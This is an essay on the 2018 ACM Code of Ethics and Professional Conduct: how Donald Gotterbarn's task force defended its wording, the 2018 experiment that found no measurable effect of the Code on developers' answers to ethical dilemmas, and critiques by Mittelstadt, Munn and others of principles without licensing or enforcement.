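# Criticisms of Professional Codes and Donald Gotterbarn's Defence of the ACM Code of Ethics

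## What is the ACM Code of Ethics for, and how did its authors defend its wording?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, is an international membership society for computing professionals and researchers. Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession* gives its membership as nearly 100,000 people in 190 countries in July 2018. That month, the ACM announced the current version of its ethics code, the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (the Code). ACM members agree to abide by the Code, and its authors hope that everyone else in computing will use it too.

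Critics of professional codes doubt that a document like the ACM Code of Ethics changes what programmers do at work. Whether that counts as a failure depends partly on what the Code is for, and the people who wrote the 2018 version had definite views on this. Donald Gotterbarn, a professor emeritus of computing at East Tennessee State University, chaired their task force of about 25 people. East Tennessee State University's *Gotterbarn receives ACM award* (2018) mentions his doctorate in philosophy, his divinity degree and his part in writing the previous Code, that of 1992. ACM's *Donald Gotterbarn*, a speaker's biography, adds practical work, such as testing software for the US Navy and certifying software for vote-counting machines. Much of the defence of the 2018 Code attributed to Gotterbarn was made jointly with others.

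### From policing members to guiding decisions

ACM's archive of its older codes begins with guidelines from 1966, followed by a Code of Professional Conduct in 1972 and the first Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct in 1992. In the 1993 article *Using the new ACM code of ethics in decision making*, Anderson, Johnson, Gotterbarn and colleagues write that professional associations used to want such codes because they helped an occupation establish itself as a profession. Together with a review board that could deter misconduct, a code also helped persuade the public that the profession deserved to regulate itself.

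The 1992 revision moved away from this. According to *Making a Positive Impact*, the December 2016 article that opened the latest round of revision, ACM dropped rules that tied members to particular technologies, because such rules go out of date, and wrote broad aspirations instead. ACM also made education and guidance the Code's main purpose, whereas the older version was mainly for monitoring members' behaviour. The text adopted in October 1992 had 24 "imperatives", each a statement of personal responsibility (ACM, 1992).

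After twenty-five years, the examples in the 1992 code had aged more than its principles. Gotterbarn recalled that when he worked on that text, computing "didn't run pacemakers" and social media did not exist. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), he said the revision was a response to the pace of technical change, not to the scandals then surrounding Uber and Facebook. The task force published three drafts for comment, the last open until 10 February 2018. The ACM Council adopted the final text on 22 June.

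That text (ACM, 2018) has 25 principles in four parts. The first part has seven general ethical principles, on matters such as harm, honesty, discrimination, privacy and confidentiality. The second has nine professional responsibilities, including "Perform work only in areas of competence" (Principle 2.6). The third has seven principles for leaders, meaning managers, teachers and anyone else with influence over a group. Under Principle 3.7, which is new since 1992, leaders should "take special care of systems that become integrated into the infrastructure of society". The last part has two principles on compliance, and the penalties are set out in a separate enforcement policy.

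Each principle is a short statement followed by guidance, which contains most of the detail. Principle 1.2, for example, is just "Avoid harm", but the four paragraphs under it define harm, distinguish intended from unintended harm, and explain when a professional may have to bypass a manager to report a risk.

### A guide for positive action

The best-known explanation of the Code is *ACM Code of Ethics: A Guide for Positive Action* (Gotterbarn, Bruckman et al., 2017), which appeared in the January 2018 issue of ACM's magazine, while Draft 3 was open for comment. Gotterbarn and Bruckman wrote it with Catherine Flick, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf. By "positive action" they meant that a code should do more than list what members may not do. It should state the profession's values publicly, so that outsiders know what to expect of computing professionals. It should also inspire, and help people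 make decisions.

For example, they observed that many harassment policies only prohibit things, so they added a call to create open and inclusive spaces. Gotterbarn and Wolf gave a more ordinary example in their preface to the booklet. A reading app lets people with poor eyesight enlarge the text, as the specification required, but the instructions for doing so are in a tiny font. The programmers failed these users without doing anything forbidden, so no prohibition would have prevented the mistake. A habit of asking who else the work affects might have, and Gotterbarn and Wolf describe prompting that question as a primary function of the Code.

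The preamble describes the Code as a basis for making decisions, "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems." Several principles may apply to one case, with different weight, and the reader has to think the case through with the public good as the paramount consideration. The booklet offers a four-step method for doing so, called CARE. Gotterbarn also told Xconomy that the Code is not a complete list of choices and obligations, since new circumstances will bring problems that nobody foresaw. He was much firmer about its general direction, saying that programmers and company leaders should ask themselves whether to help with work that damages society, and that the Code states "a thousand times" that they should not.

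### "Should" and "must"

The same reasoning shaped the choice of verbs. Draft 1 still had members pledge "As an ACM member I will", and its guidance used "must" freely. By Draft 3 the wording had become "A computing professional should". Gotterbarn and colleagues counted 76 uses of "should" in that draft and three of "must", though they seem to have overlooked a fourth "must" in the principle on retiring old systems. Some commenters were uneasy about the two words. The article defends the choice on the grounds that the Code is aspirational and that its principles can conflict.

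The second reason is logical. If two principles both bind without exception, and a professional faces a situation in which nobody could satisfy both, then any choice violates the Code, even one that is plainly right. If the principles use "should" instead, one can take priority over the other, and the professional can openly explain why it did.

An engineer at a firm that makes heart monitors might find in confidential test data that the device sometimes misses a dangerous rhythm. Principle 1.7 protects trade secrets and research data, while Principle 1.2 obliges the engineer to report signs of risk. The engineer can at first follow both by telling managers who already have a right to see the data. If the managers do nothing, the two principles can conflict. Under the guidance to 1.2, it may then be necessary to "blow the whistle", but a regulator cannot judge the fault without the data.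 Principle 1.7 makes an exception for evidence that someone has violated the law, the organisation's rules or the Code, but an honest design fault need not be evidence of any of these.

If both principles were absolute, the engineer would have to break one of them, whether by staying silent or by disclosing the danger. Under the task force's wording, the engineer weighs the danger to patients against the firm's claim to secrecy. The engineer should also check the facts first because, according to the guidance, misguided reports are themselves harmful. Draft 3 made this case easier because it put every other principle of the Code ahead of confidentiality. The final exception is narrower, so the decision depends more on the engineer's judgement.

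The argument is sound, but it counts only against unconditional duties that can collide, not against a "must" with a built-in exception. The Code already has one in Principle 2.3, under which professionals must abide by existing rules "unless there is a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise". The task force could have written more of the principles in this form, and probably did not because of the first reason, the wish to set out aspirations. The drawback is that someone who neglects a "should" for convenience can afterwards call the lapse a judgement. The authors' safeguard against this is the expectation that professionals will explain their reasoning.

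Counting "must" also understates how much of the text is meant to be binding. Deliberately false claims and prejudicial discrimination are "violations of the Code", and the guidance on harm refers to obligations. The three uses of "must" that the authors defended did not all survive. In Draft 3 the preamble said that professionals "must always support the public good", which the authors explained as a reminder of what comes first when principles conflict. In the final preamble they "should reflect" on the wider effects of their work, "consistently supporting the public good". "Must" now appears twice in Principle 2.3, once in 2.6 on admitting a lack of competence, once in 2.8 on the precautions needed when disrupting a malicious system without authorisation, and once in 2.5. There, issues that might result in major risk "must be reported to appropriate parties", where Draft 3 had "should".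 That change matters a good deal for the engineer with the heart monitor, although the guidance does not say whether a regulator is an appropriate party.

### Objections during the drafting

Some respondents told the task force that "the public good", which the Code uses to settle conflicts between principles, was too vague to mean anything, and that there are many societies with important differences between them. Gotterbarn and colleagues conceded that the words are very broad. They saw four options for a code with a worldwide readership: use a general term, pick one or a few societies, try to list all the relevant ones, or leave society out. They chose the general term as the practical option. They meant "the public" to cover all affected people without treating them as alike, and they held that people recognise a broad sense of good even when they disagree about a particular case.

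This is a fair defence of the word, but it helps less when two engineers disagree about what the public good requires of them in practice. Principle 1.1 of the final text gives them one more guideline: when the interests of groups conflict, the needs of the less advantaged should get more attention and priority.

Respondents objected more sharply to "Avoid harm", because some military and police systems exist partly to cause harm and the principle seemed to rule out working on them. In *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, an essay in Scientific American, Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, mentions a government weapons designer who asked whether the job itself violated the Code. Draft 3 therefore added a sentence requiring those responsible for intentional harm to ensure that it was ethically justified and to minimise unintended harm. ACM (2017) explained in a footnote to its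 comparison of the drafts that the addition was meant to make clear that the Code "does not prohibit working in the defense industry".

Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, found a flaw in this. In Becker's example, a team wants to end a war and can build either a device that disables electronics or a hydrogen bomb. A duty to minimise only unintended harm gives the team no reason to prefer the first. The final text fixes the flaw with the words "In either case, ensure that all harm is minimized." Becker had made the criticism on Twitter in the summer of 2018 but could not say what caused the change, and reported that ACM's ethics team never responded to the detailed version of the argument.

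Two of Becker's points still apply after the repair. First, the principle does not require the good to outweigh the harm. Second, it leaves the people who intend the harm to decide whether it is justified, whereas a university researcher needs an independent board's approval for a study that carries more than a minimal risk. The second point applies beyond the wording of this principle, because the whole Code leaves judgement to the professional.

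Other readers thought the task force had strayed from its subject. In *Keep the ACM Code of Ethics As It Is*, a letter to the magazine, Alexander Simonelis urged members to reject the draft. He complained that it would have computing people enforce hiring quotas, create "safe spaces", counter harassment, protect privacy and secure the public good, though they are not personnel specialists, lawyers, police officers or elected leaders. He wrote that ACM is "a computing society, not a society of activists for social justice". He added that the draft had nothing significant and new on security and hacking, which he considered probably the greatest ethical gap in computing.

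Flick and Miller answered for the authors. They wrote that ethical and social responsibility are part of professionalism, and that computing professionals can help lawyers and politicians, who do not always fully understand complex modern systems. In their view, everyone understands harm, dignity and safety, but it is computing professionals who can apply these ideas in technical decisions. They also thought that Simonelis had misread the draft in many places.

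His letter was wrong about Draft 3 on some points. The draft encouraged "diverse teams" but contained no quotas, and it had a new principle, 2.9, on making systems "robustly and usably secure". He was closer to the text on "safe spaces", since the draft did speak of "safe, inclusive spaces for all people". The final version instead says that professionals should "foster fair participation of all people". It is not known whether his letter influenced that change. The reply is strongest on design decisions, where a programmer may be the only person who can see that a system will expose someone's data. It does less to show why a computing society should have its own rules on harassment, which is a problem in every workplace.

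Finally, some commenters wanted a code short enough to fit on a business card, and Gotterbarn and colleagues admitted that people might skip a long one. They chose a middle length because the Code has to cover many kinds of work and its guidance is meant to be used during an ethical analysis. They hoped it would suit both a quick scan and a careful reading. This reasoning assumes that readers will open the Code when they have a decision to make. *Making a Positive Impact* had already conceded that a code "has little influence" if it sits in the "unread appendix of a book".

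## Did the 2018 experiment show that the ACM Code has no effect on developers?

In November 2018, less than five months after ACM adopted the new Code, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University presented *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave some participants the Code and others only a general statement about ethics, then asked everyone how they would handle a series of dilemmas. The two groups gave similar answers.

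The experiment does not support the title of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), because it could reliably detect only a large effect and compared the Code with another appeal to ethics. The data do support Emerson Murphy-Hill's weaker claim in the release that "we were unable to find any effect". Brent Mittelstadt has since cited the result in arguing that principles alone cannot make AI ethical, and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats it as evidence against governing AI by ethical guidelines.

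### How the experiment worked

The researchers used vignettes, short descriptions of an ethical dilemma to which people say how they would respond. They had first tried interviewing software engineering researchers about their own ethical decisions, but concluded that people might not remember such decisions or want to discuss them face to face. So they turned to Software Engineering Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and sorted 82 posts about ethics into six clusters:

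- responsibility to report
- user data collection
- intellectual property
- code quality
- honesty to customers
- management of staff and time

From these they wrote 15 vignettes, and they adapted six more from an older study of business students. Nine graduate students tried out all 21. The researchers kept 11, favouring those on which the students had disagreed, because people don't need a code to answer easy questions. They also made sure to keep two that resembled recent scandals. One was the dispute over an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo and later joined Uber. The other was "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen's software kept a car's emissions within the legal limits only when it detected an inspection.

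The participants were 63 undergraduates and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. The students earned extra credit in a software engineering course, and the researchers recruited the professionals through a survey company. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 34 students and 56 professionals to a control group, which did not receive the Code but read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals read that the ACM Code was the backbone, saw a brief version of it, and could open the full text in another browser tab.

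Everyone then answered the 11 vignettes in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure". In the Waymo vignette, they could either download data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home or stay later at the office. One student and 11 professionals chose the download.

For each vignette, McNamara and colleagues ran a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether one group's ranks tend to be higher than the other's. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the Code had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. But eleven independent tests at that threshold would have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm, so the researchers applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. If only one of the eleven vignettes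 shows an effect, its p-value has to be below about 0.0045 to count as significant.

No vignette showed a significant difference for either students or professionals. The researchers repeated the student analysis without two people who had neither opened the full Code nor spent thirty seconds on the page about the company, and the result did not change.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

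The answers to the vignette on user data collection show why a result like this is hard to interpret.

| Group | Option A | Unsure | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the Code (29) | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Students in the control group (34) | 15 | 7 | 12 |
| Professionals shown the Code (49) | 15 | 5 | 29 |
| Professionals in the control group (56) | 22 | 8 | 26 |

Among students, 28% of those shown the Code chose option A, against 44% of the control group. This 16-point gap amounts to only about five people, and random assignment could easily have put a few more students who already favoured option A into the control group. The same kind of test on these counts, with "unsure" ranked between the two options, gives a p-value of about 0.15, so chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly one experiment in seven. The 95% confidence interval, the usual range of effects compatible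 with the data, runs from a 40-point fall in the share choosing option A to a 7-point rise. For professionals the gap is smaller, 31% against 39%, and the interval runs from a 27-point fall to a rise of almost 10 points.

So the Code may have changed many people's answers on this vignette or nobody's. The gaps for students and professionals are in the same direction, which is weak evidence of an effect, but among eleven vignettes a few will match this way by chance.

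The paper gives no estimate of the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect, but the group sizes allow a rough one. Suppose half of the control group would choose option A. For the experiment to detect an effect four times out of five at the ordinary 0.05 threshold, the Code would have to change that share by about 33 percentage points among students, for example from 50% to 17%, and by about 26 points among professionals. At the stricter threshold for a single affected vignette, the figures are about 41 and 33 points. Few people would expect a few minutes with any document to have so large an effect. Detecting a 10-point change would take nearly 400 people in each group, even at the 0.05 threshold.

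One result would have counted as significant without the correction. On the general intellectual property vignette, 35 of the 49 professionals shown the Code chose option A, compared with 28 of the 56 in the control group. The same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is the only p-value below 0.05 among the 22 comparisons (eleven for students and eleven for professionals), and chance alone would produce about one, so discounting the result was right.

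The researchers could have learned more from the same participants by deciding in advance which answers the Code favoured, giving each person a score across all the vignettes, and comparing the groups once. That would have shown whether the Code had a small effect spread over many decisions, which is easy to miss with eleven separate tests. It would also have shown whether the Code improved answers. Their tests only show a net shift towards A or B, so they would not detect an effect if the Code moved equal numbers of people in opposite directions.

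### What the experiment compared

The other main difficulty, which a larger sample would not remove, is that the control group also heard about ethics. They were told that they had joined a company with strong ethical standards, and a message like that can affect people's choices. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) describes a 1979 experiment by Hegarty and Sims in which 165 business students made a series of decisions about whether to pay a kickback. Students who first received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour behaved more ethically than those whose letter did not mention ethics. If the general statement in the 2018 experiment worked in the same way, the control group had already received part of the benefit that a code might bring. The experiment therefore tested what the Code adds to a general reminder. Testing whether the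 Code is better than nothing would have required a third group that read nothing about ethics.

The participants also had little contact with the Code. The students saw Draft 2 because the final version did not exist yet. The questionnaire included the brief version, but participants had to open another page to read the full text, including the guidance. The researchers tracked whether students opened that page, but they did not track professionals because they thought it would raise privacy problems. Only 39 of the 105 professionals said they had already known that ACM had a code.

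On the other hand, the participants had just been told that their company was built on the Code, and they could consult it while they answered. A working developer who last read the Code years ago has much less help from it. If the text made a dramatic difference to people's judgement, the effect should have been easier to see under these conditions. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that simply handing people the Code has no dramatic effect, but it did not test what the Code does when people learn it over several years or when colleagues use it to discuss a decision.

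The questionnaire also allowed only two actions, and McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that real situations rarely have so few. Much of the Code's advice for the engineer with the heart monitor concerns the steps between silence and disclosure. Someone who learned those steps from the Code might still choose the same answer as someone who had not.

Finally, the participants reported what they would do, and nothing depended on their answers. The usual worry is that people behave worse than they say they will, but a study of intentions can also understate an influence. In their meta-analysis *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño statistically pooled over thirty years of research on unethical decisions at work. To their surprise, several of the factors they examined predicted actual behaviour better than they predicted intentions.

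### The Dieselgate answers

The experiment's one significant result did not concern the Code. After the vignettes, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. Nobody mentioned the Waymo dispute, but 19 students mentioned Dieselgate, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. The counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students were willing (p = 0.013 for the difference). McNamara and colleagues suggested that perhaps developers would decide better if they saw the parallels between their own work and well-known scandals. *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (Anandayuvaraj, 2022), a short review of the paper, noted that the sample was very small but also described such stories as possible lessons.

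The result does not establish that news stories improve ethical decisions, though the idea is reasonable to test. The researchers did not randomly assign students to know about the Volkswagen scandal, and students who follow news about corporate wrongdoing may already care more about ethics. The order of the questions also matters, because a student who had just agreed to write the software had a reason not to mention the scandal afterwards. Even if knowing the story did change the answers, students may have learned only that this particular trick ends in disgrace and enormous costs. To show that news stories improve decisions in general, researchers would have to give them to a random half of the participants and then ask about a different kind of case.

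The professionals' answers to the same vignette are more troubling for the Code. Only one of them mentioned Dieselgate. The Code fairly clearly favours refusing to write the software, given Principle 2.3 on following existing rules. If the options appeared in the same order as for the students, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code were willing to write the software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a 13-point reduction in willingness to a 24-point increase. A small benefit is still possible, but the Code probably did not deter a large share of these developers from helping to deceive a regulator.

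### Earlier research on codes

McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on Cleek and Leonard's *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (1998) and adapted from it the vignettes that did not come from Stack Exchange. Cleek and Leonard gave 150 business students seven scenarios and concluded that corporate codes do not influence ethical decisions. In their own survey of the literature, however, McNamara and colleagues list six studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

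Kaptein and Schwartz found the same disagreement on a larger scale when they reviewed 79 studies of companies' codes. Codes were effective in 35% of the studies, the relationship was weak in 16%, there was no significant relationship in 33%, and the results were mixed in 14%. One study suggested that codes could do harm. Kaptein and Schwartz attributed the disagreement to differences in definitions and methods and to a lack of theory. One weakness of such a tally is that a study too small to detect an effect counts as much against codes as a large study that finds none.

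A meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart and colleagues, which avoids this by combining the data, found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, while enforcing one was associated with fewer of them. This fits the 2018 result quite well, since the fictional company had a code but the participants faced no consequences for ignoring it. The finding is not settled, because *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a meta-analysis in a University of Maryland dissertation, found a positive and significant effect for codes themselves, as well as for enforcement and support from top management.

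Nearly all of this research is about codes that companies write for their own staff, and a professional society has much less influence over a developer's daily work. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (Somers, 2001) compared the two kinds. Employees perceived less wrongdoing at companies that had their own codes, although they were no more likely to report what they saw. Professional codes were not associated with a difference in either. These are correlations, and companies that adopt codes may be better run in other ways. Still, evidence that company codes work does not necessarily apply to the ACM Code.

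### Studies since 2018

No one seems to have published a replication of the 2018 experiment, although the researchers made their materials available for that purpose. More recent research has mostly been about what else affects the choices of developers and students.

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 people who work in software, about a third of them in Africa and a quarter in Western Europe. Respondents described problems such as companies encouraging excessive data collection or putting off accessibility work because of the budget. Obstacles included deadlines and pressure from investors, and many respondents lacked the support they needed to deal with the problems they noticed. The survey relies on what people said about their own employers and did not test any code of ethics. But it points to a constraint that the vignettes left out, which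 is that a real lead developer may not have the authority to carry out the action they would choose on a questionnaire.

Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, came closer to studying real conduct. They asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States which companies they had applied to, and separately how they felt about issues such as military work and invasions of privacy. When the two sets of answers conflicted, the researchers pointed this out in the survey and asked for an explanation. A student who strongly objected to military uses of their work might, for example, have applied to Amazon, which has military contracts.

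Most respondents ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. Those whose applications conflicted with their views often said that they wanted the money or that unethical employers were impossible to avoid. One wrote that they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. The survey had a small sample of volunteers and no comparison group without ethics teaching, so it cannot measure what such teaching achieves. But all the respondents came from schools that taught some AI ethics, and many could say exactly which of their own principles they were setting aside. Reading another statement of those principles would probably not have changed much for them.

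## Can ethical principles work in computing and AI without licensing or strong penalties?

Many of the students in that last survey knew their own principles and applied to the companies anyway. A doctor who ignores professional principles risks a lawsuit and the loss of a licence, while a programmer usually risks neither. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, built an argument on this comparison in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI, and many had chosen ones close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought this resemblance made the AI principles seem more credible than they were. He doubted that they would achieve much without four things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

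### What medicine has and software lacks

Doctors share a basic aim, the health of the patient. Professional codes and regulation back it with a fiduciary duty, a legally recognised duty to put another person's interests first. Developers have no equivalent of the patient. The people who build a system for pricing insurance, the insurer that buys it and the customers who pay the prices may want different things, and Mittelstadt pointed out that companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. Some developers will still act on conscience, and Mittelstadt took some hope from protests by Google employees, as Gotterbarn had in the Xconomy interview. But he thought it unacceptable for the public to depend on people who are willing to make large personal sacrifices.

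Mittelstadt also wrote that AI developers make no commitment to public service, and this objection mostly holds. ACM members are a partial exception because they agree to a code that makes the public good paramount. Stahl and Winter (2025), in *The Future of Professional Ethics in Computing*, cite the Code as an expression of the commitment at the core of all professions. But a member's promise to the ACM does not by itself give a legal claim to anyone the software harms, and the member's employer has made no such promise.

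The second difference is that medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and it learned some of this from terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings, and in the United States the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. Software engineering, which Mittelstadt considers the closest analogue to AI development, has no agreed "standard of care" against which a court could judge a programmer. He describes the codes of the ACM and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) as "comparatively short, theoretical, and lacking in grounded advice".

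This is a little harsh on the 2018 Code, which has guidance under every principle and accompanying case studies. Still, the American Medical Association's code covers many more individual practices and technologies, in far more detail. Developers also get less feedback than doctors. A surgeon often sees the result of a mistake, whereas someone who chose the training data for a lending model may never hear about the people it wrongly turned down. Without that feedback, it is hard for developers to learn from their errors and build norms of good practice.

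Third, medicine has ways of turning principles into practice. Doctors rarely reason directly from "do good" to a treatment, because they can rely on hospital policies, ethics committees and earlier cases. Mittelstadt argues that AI developers have to translate principles into practice as they see fit, and that each step needs its own justification. Suppose everyone on a team agrees that a lending model should be fair. One engineer takes this to mean approving the same share of applicants from two groups, and another takes it to mean approving exactly those who will repay. If repayment rates differ between the groups, the team cannot do both, and its agreement on fairness does not help it choose. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, and using them in a company takes time and money.

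The last difference is accountability. Patients can sue for malpractice, and a medical board can end a doctor's career. Software developers don't need a licence, except in some countries. Mittelstadt wrote that the ACM and the IEEE can't formally punish members beyond expelling them, and an expelled member can keep working.

Some of his evidence on this point is weaker than he suggests. He cites the 2018 experiment as showing that the ACM Code "has little effect on the day-to-day decision-making" of professionals and students, but McNamara and colleagues measured answers to fictional dilemmas, not decisions made at work. The 2010 meta-analysis supports him better because it found an effect only for enforced codes.

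Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine also doesn't show which of the four differences matters most. If principles work in medicine mainly because of licensing, a voluntary society like the ACM can do very little, but it could supply some detailed precedents and shared culture if those matter more. His conclusion doesn't depend on the answer, because he claims only that principles are not enough to guarantee ethical AI, and a code could do some good without guaranteeing it.

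### Licences for developers, ethics for companies

Mittelstadt wanted to keep principles, but he also wanted independent audits, documentation of models and datasets, and case studies of real commercial systems so that the field could build its own precedents. He warned against treating every ethical dispute as a design flaw with a technical fix. His two most far-reaching proposals were to license some developers and to hold organisations, as well as individuals, to ethical standards.

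He calls it a "regulatory oddity" that society licenses professions that serve the public but not the people who build systems to replace part of those professions' work. Because AI developers come from so many fields, he would start licensing with those who work on high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

A licence would help the engineer with the heart monitor. Refusing to approve a dangerous device would still take courage, but the engineer could tell the managers that approving it might end the engineer's own career, and the firm could not give the job to someone without a licence. Licensing would work less well for large AI systems, because teams spread over several countries often build them, and Mittelstadt concedes that investigators can rarely trace a problem to one person. Earlier proposals to license computing professionals had little success.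 An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) suggests starting instead with lawyers, who already answer to professional rules. Firms that employ both lawyers and developers would then probably adopt internal measures to comply with AI guidelines.

The proposal about organisations is based on the observation that a code for individuals focuses on the programmer who behaved badly and does not address a business model that would have caused the same harm with any programmer. The software workers surveyed in 2025 described this kind of problem. Their employers put off accessibility work because of the budget, and another promise from the developers would not have funded it.

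### Are the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless?

In *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), Luke Munn went further than Mittelstadt, arguing that AI principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless, and that they divert money and people from more useful work such as auditing. One defender of ethical guidelines has since answered all three charges, and some of the answers suit the ACM Code better than others.

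Munn calls ethical principles "meaningless" because companies can stretch words like "fairness" to fit whatever they already do. He notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI in the name of sustainability. The reply to Munn is that people who define privacy differently still agree about many cases, and that a guideline can require developers to choose a definition, act on it and tell others what they chose. One set of guidelines has more than 70 detailed requirements under its general principles. Under these guidelines, for example, accuracy may matter more than explainability in healthcare, while explainability is much more important in policing.

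Part of this reply also applies to the ACM, because Gotterbarn's task force deliberately chose broad words and expected professionals to explain their decisions. But the Code has far fewer requirements that an outsider could check, so two members can read "Avoid harm" differently and both say they followed it.

The charge of isolation is about the places where developers learn and work. Munn describes computing degrees that teach little or no ethics and technology companies with sexist or racist cultures, and he doubts that a list of principles can make up for either. He cites interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies involved in AI development. Everyone interviewed said ethics was important, but nobody said their development practices took it into account. He also cites the ACM experiment and adds that developers "did not alter their established ways of working", which the experiment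 could not observe.

Guidelines can require companies to improve their culture, for instance by consulting affected groups and tolerating very little unethical behaviour. This reply is unconvincing, because a company with a bad culture can ignore that requirement along with the others. The ACM Code has the same problem, since its principles for leaders influence only the leaders who take them seriously.

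Munn's example of toothlessness is the outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects, which would have had no power to stop any of them. The defender of guidelines grants that they are toothless in isolation, but says this is not a fault in them, because law, technical standards or self-certification can provide the enforcement. The defender's example is the CE mark, with which manufacturers declare that a product meets European standards.

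This reply works for the ACM Code. A surgery textbook is useful even though it can't be used to strike off a surgeon. But the CE mark is a poor example of voluntary good behaviour, since European law requires it on many products and authorities can act against false declarations. The reply defends the content of a code by leaving penalties to others, and for most computing work nobody has taken responsibility for imposing them.

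### What the ACM can do to a member

The ACM does have some penalties of its own, and more of them than Mittelstadt allowed. The 1992 code mentioned only one, termination of membership for gross misconduct. In Draft 3 of the new version, ACM described the Code as a "basis for remediation", and the final text refers to remedial action under the separate enforcement policy. As that policy stood in August 2022, ACM could choose among these remedies:

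- a letter of admonishment
- counselling or community service
- a ban from conferences or volunteer roles for a set time
- a ban on publishing in some or all ACM publications
- suspension or expulsion

The process favours settlement. The chair of the Committee on Professional Ethics first decides whether a complaint is worth pursuing, and can at any point offer the member remediation, which resolves the complaint if the member accepts. A member who contests the chair's recommendation can have a hearing before the ACM's Council, which can impose a penalty only if three-quarters of all Council members agree. According to ACM, the present rules allow members to appeal against both the finding and the penalty within 30 days. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* dates the latest update of the enforcement policy to March 2024.

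Gotterbarn had told Xconomy something similar in 2018. He said the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code, but "it didn't happen a lot". The ACM now aimed to talk with people and companies, help them think through their decisions and repair any harm. An organisation that let an employee keep bullying people at a conference might not be invited back. Mostly, the ACM wanted the Code to become part of the industry's "ethical ambience".

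Preferring dialogue did not rule out severe penalties. *Upholding ACM's Principles* (Communications of the ACM, 2021) announced that the ACM Council had voted unanimously to revoke the membership of Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. The investigation found that Li had repeatedly given a student confidential information about the reviewers of the student's paper, had the student draft comments for reviewers to post as their own, and pressed the student to publish after the student had warned that the results might be wrong or falsified. The ACM banned Li from its publications until 2036. The announcement is included in the magazine's archive of Gotterbarn's articles.

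A fifteen-year publishing ban is a serious punishment for an academic, which Mittelstadt overlooks in his remark about expulsion. But it is serious because the ACM owns the journals and runs the conferences, so it would hardly affect a programmer at a bank who has never wanted to publish a paper.

Cases are also rare. In early 2023 Communications of the ACM reported five to ten complaints a year under the Code, of which two to five fell within the Code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. There were about 100 complaints a year about publications, of which about 35 were actionable. The 2022 policy also let the ACM decline a complaint if another organisation had a more substantial interest in it, or if it was the subject of legal action or a government investigation. This is sensible for a society with few investigators, but a complaint about a dangerous medical device could easily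 meet one of these conditions.

### Members, non-members and companies

Marty Wolf and Catherine Flick, who wrote the 2018 article with Gotterbarn, acknowledge in *On the Ethics of Misapplying a Code of Ethics* (2024) that computing is not a profession in the strict sense, because it has no licence that practitioners can lose and no board that hears malpractice claims from citizens. The codes of the ACM and the IEEE apply only to members. Wolf and Flick estimate that the ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society together represent no more than half a million computing professionals worldwide.

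They consider applying the codes to everyone who publishes in the societies' journals, but admit that this would reach only some of the people outside the societies. Meanwhile, AAAI, a society for AI researchers, has adapted its own code from the ACM's, and Wolf reports that IFIP, an international federation of computing societies, has adopted the ACM Code as its own. This gives the Code more readers but gives the ACM no power over them.

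Enforcing the code against companies is even harder. Wolf and Flick imagine the ACM investigating Alphabet over YouTube's recommendations. It is unclear who would conduct the interviews, whether employees could speak without fear of their employer, or what penalty would be reasonable. Technology companies also help pay for ACM conferences, so they could retaliate, and the ACM might go easier on its sponsors. Wolf and Flick instead suggest a "name and praise" system, which would identify companies that follow good practices and check that the practices work. They acknowledge that this has limits too. One is that a company that does not care about praise loses nothing by staying away.

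Wolf and Flick use the same distinction between individuals and companies against a critic, Aaditeshwar Seth. In *What's Missing in the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, Seth (2023) wanted the Code to embrace goals such as equality and "overturning unjust social and economic structures" through technology. They argue that he supported this with examples of failures by companies and governments, and so used the Code for a purpose it was not designed for.

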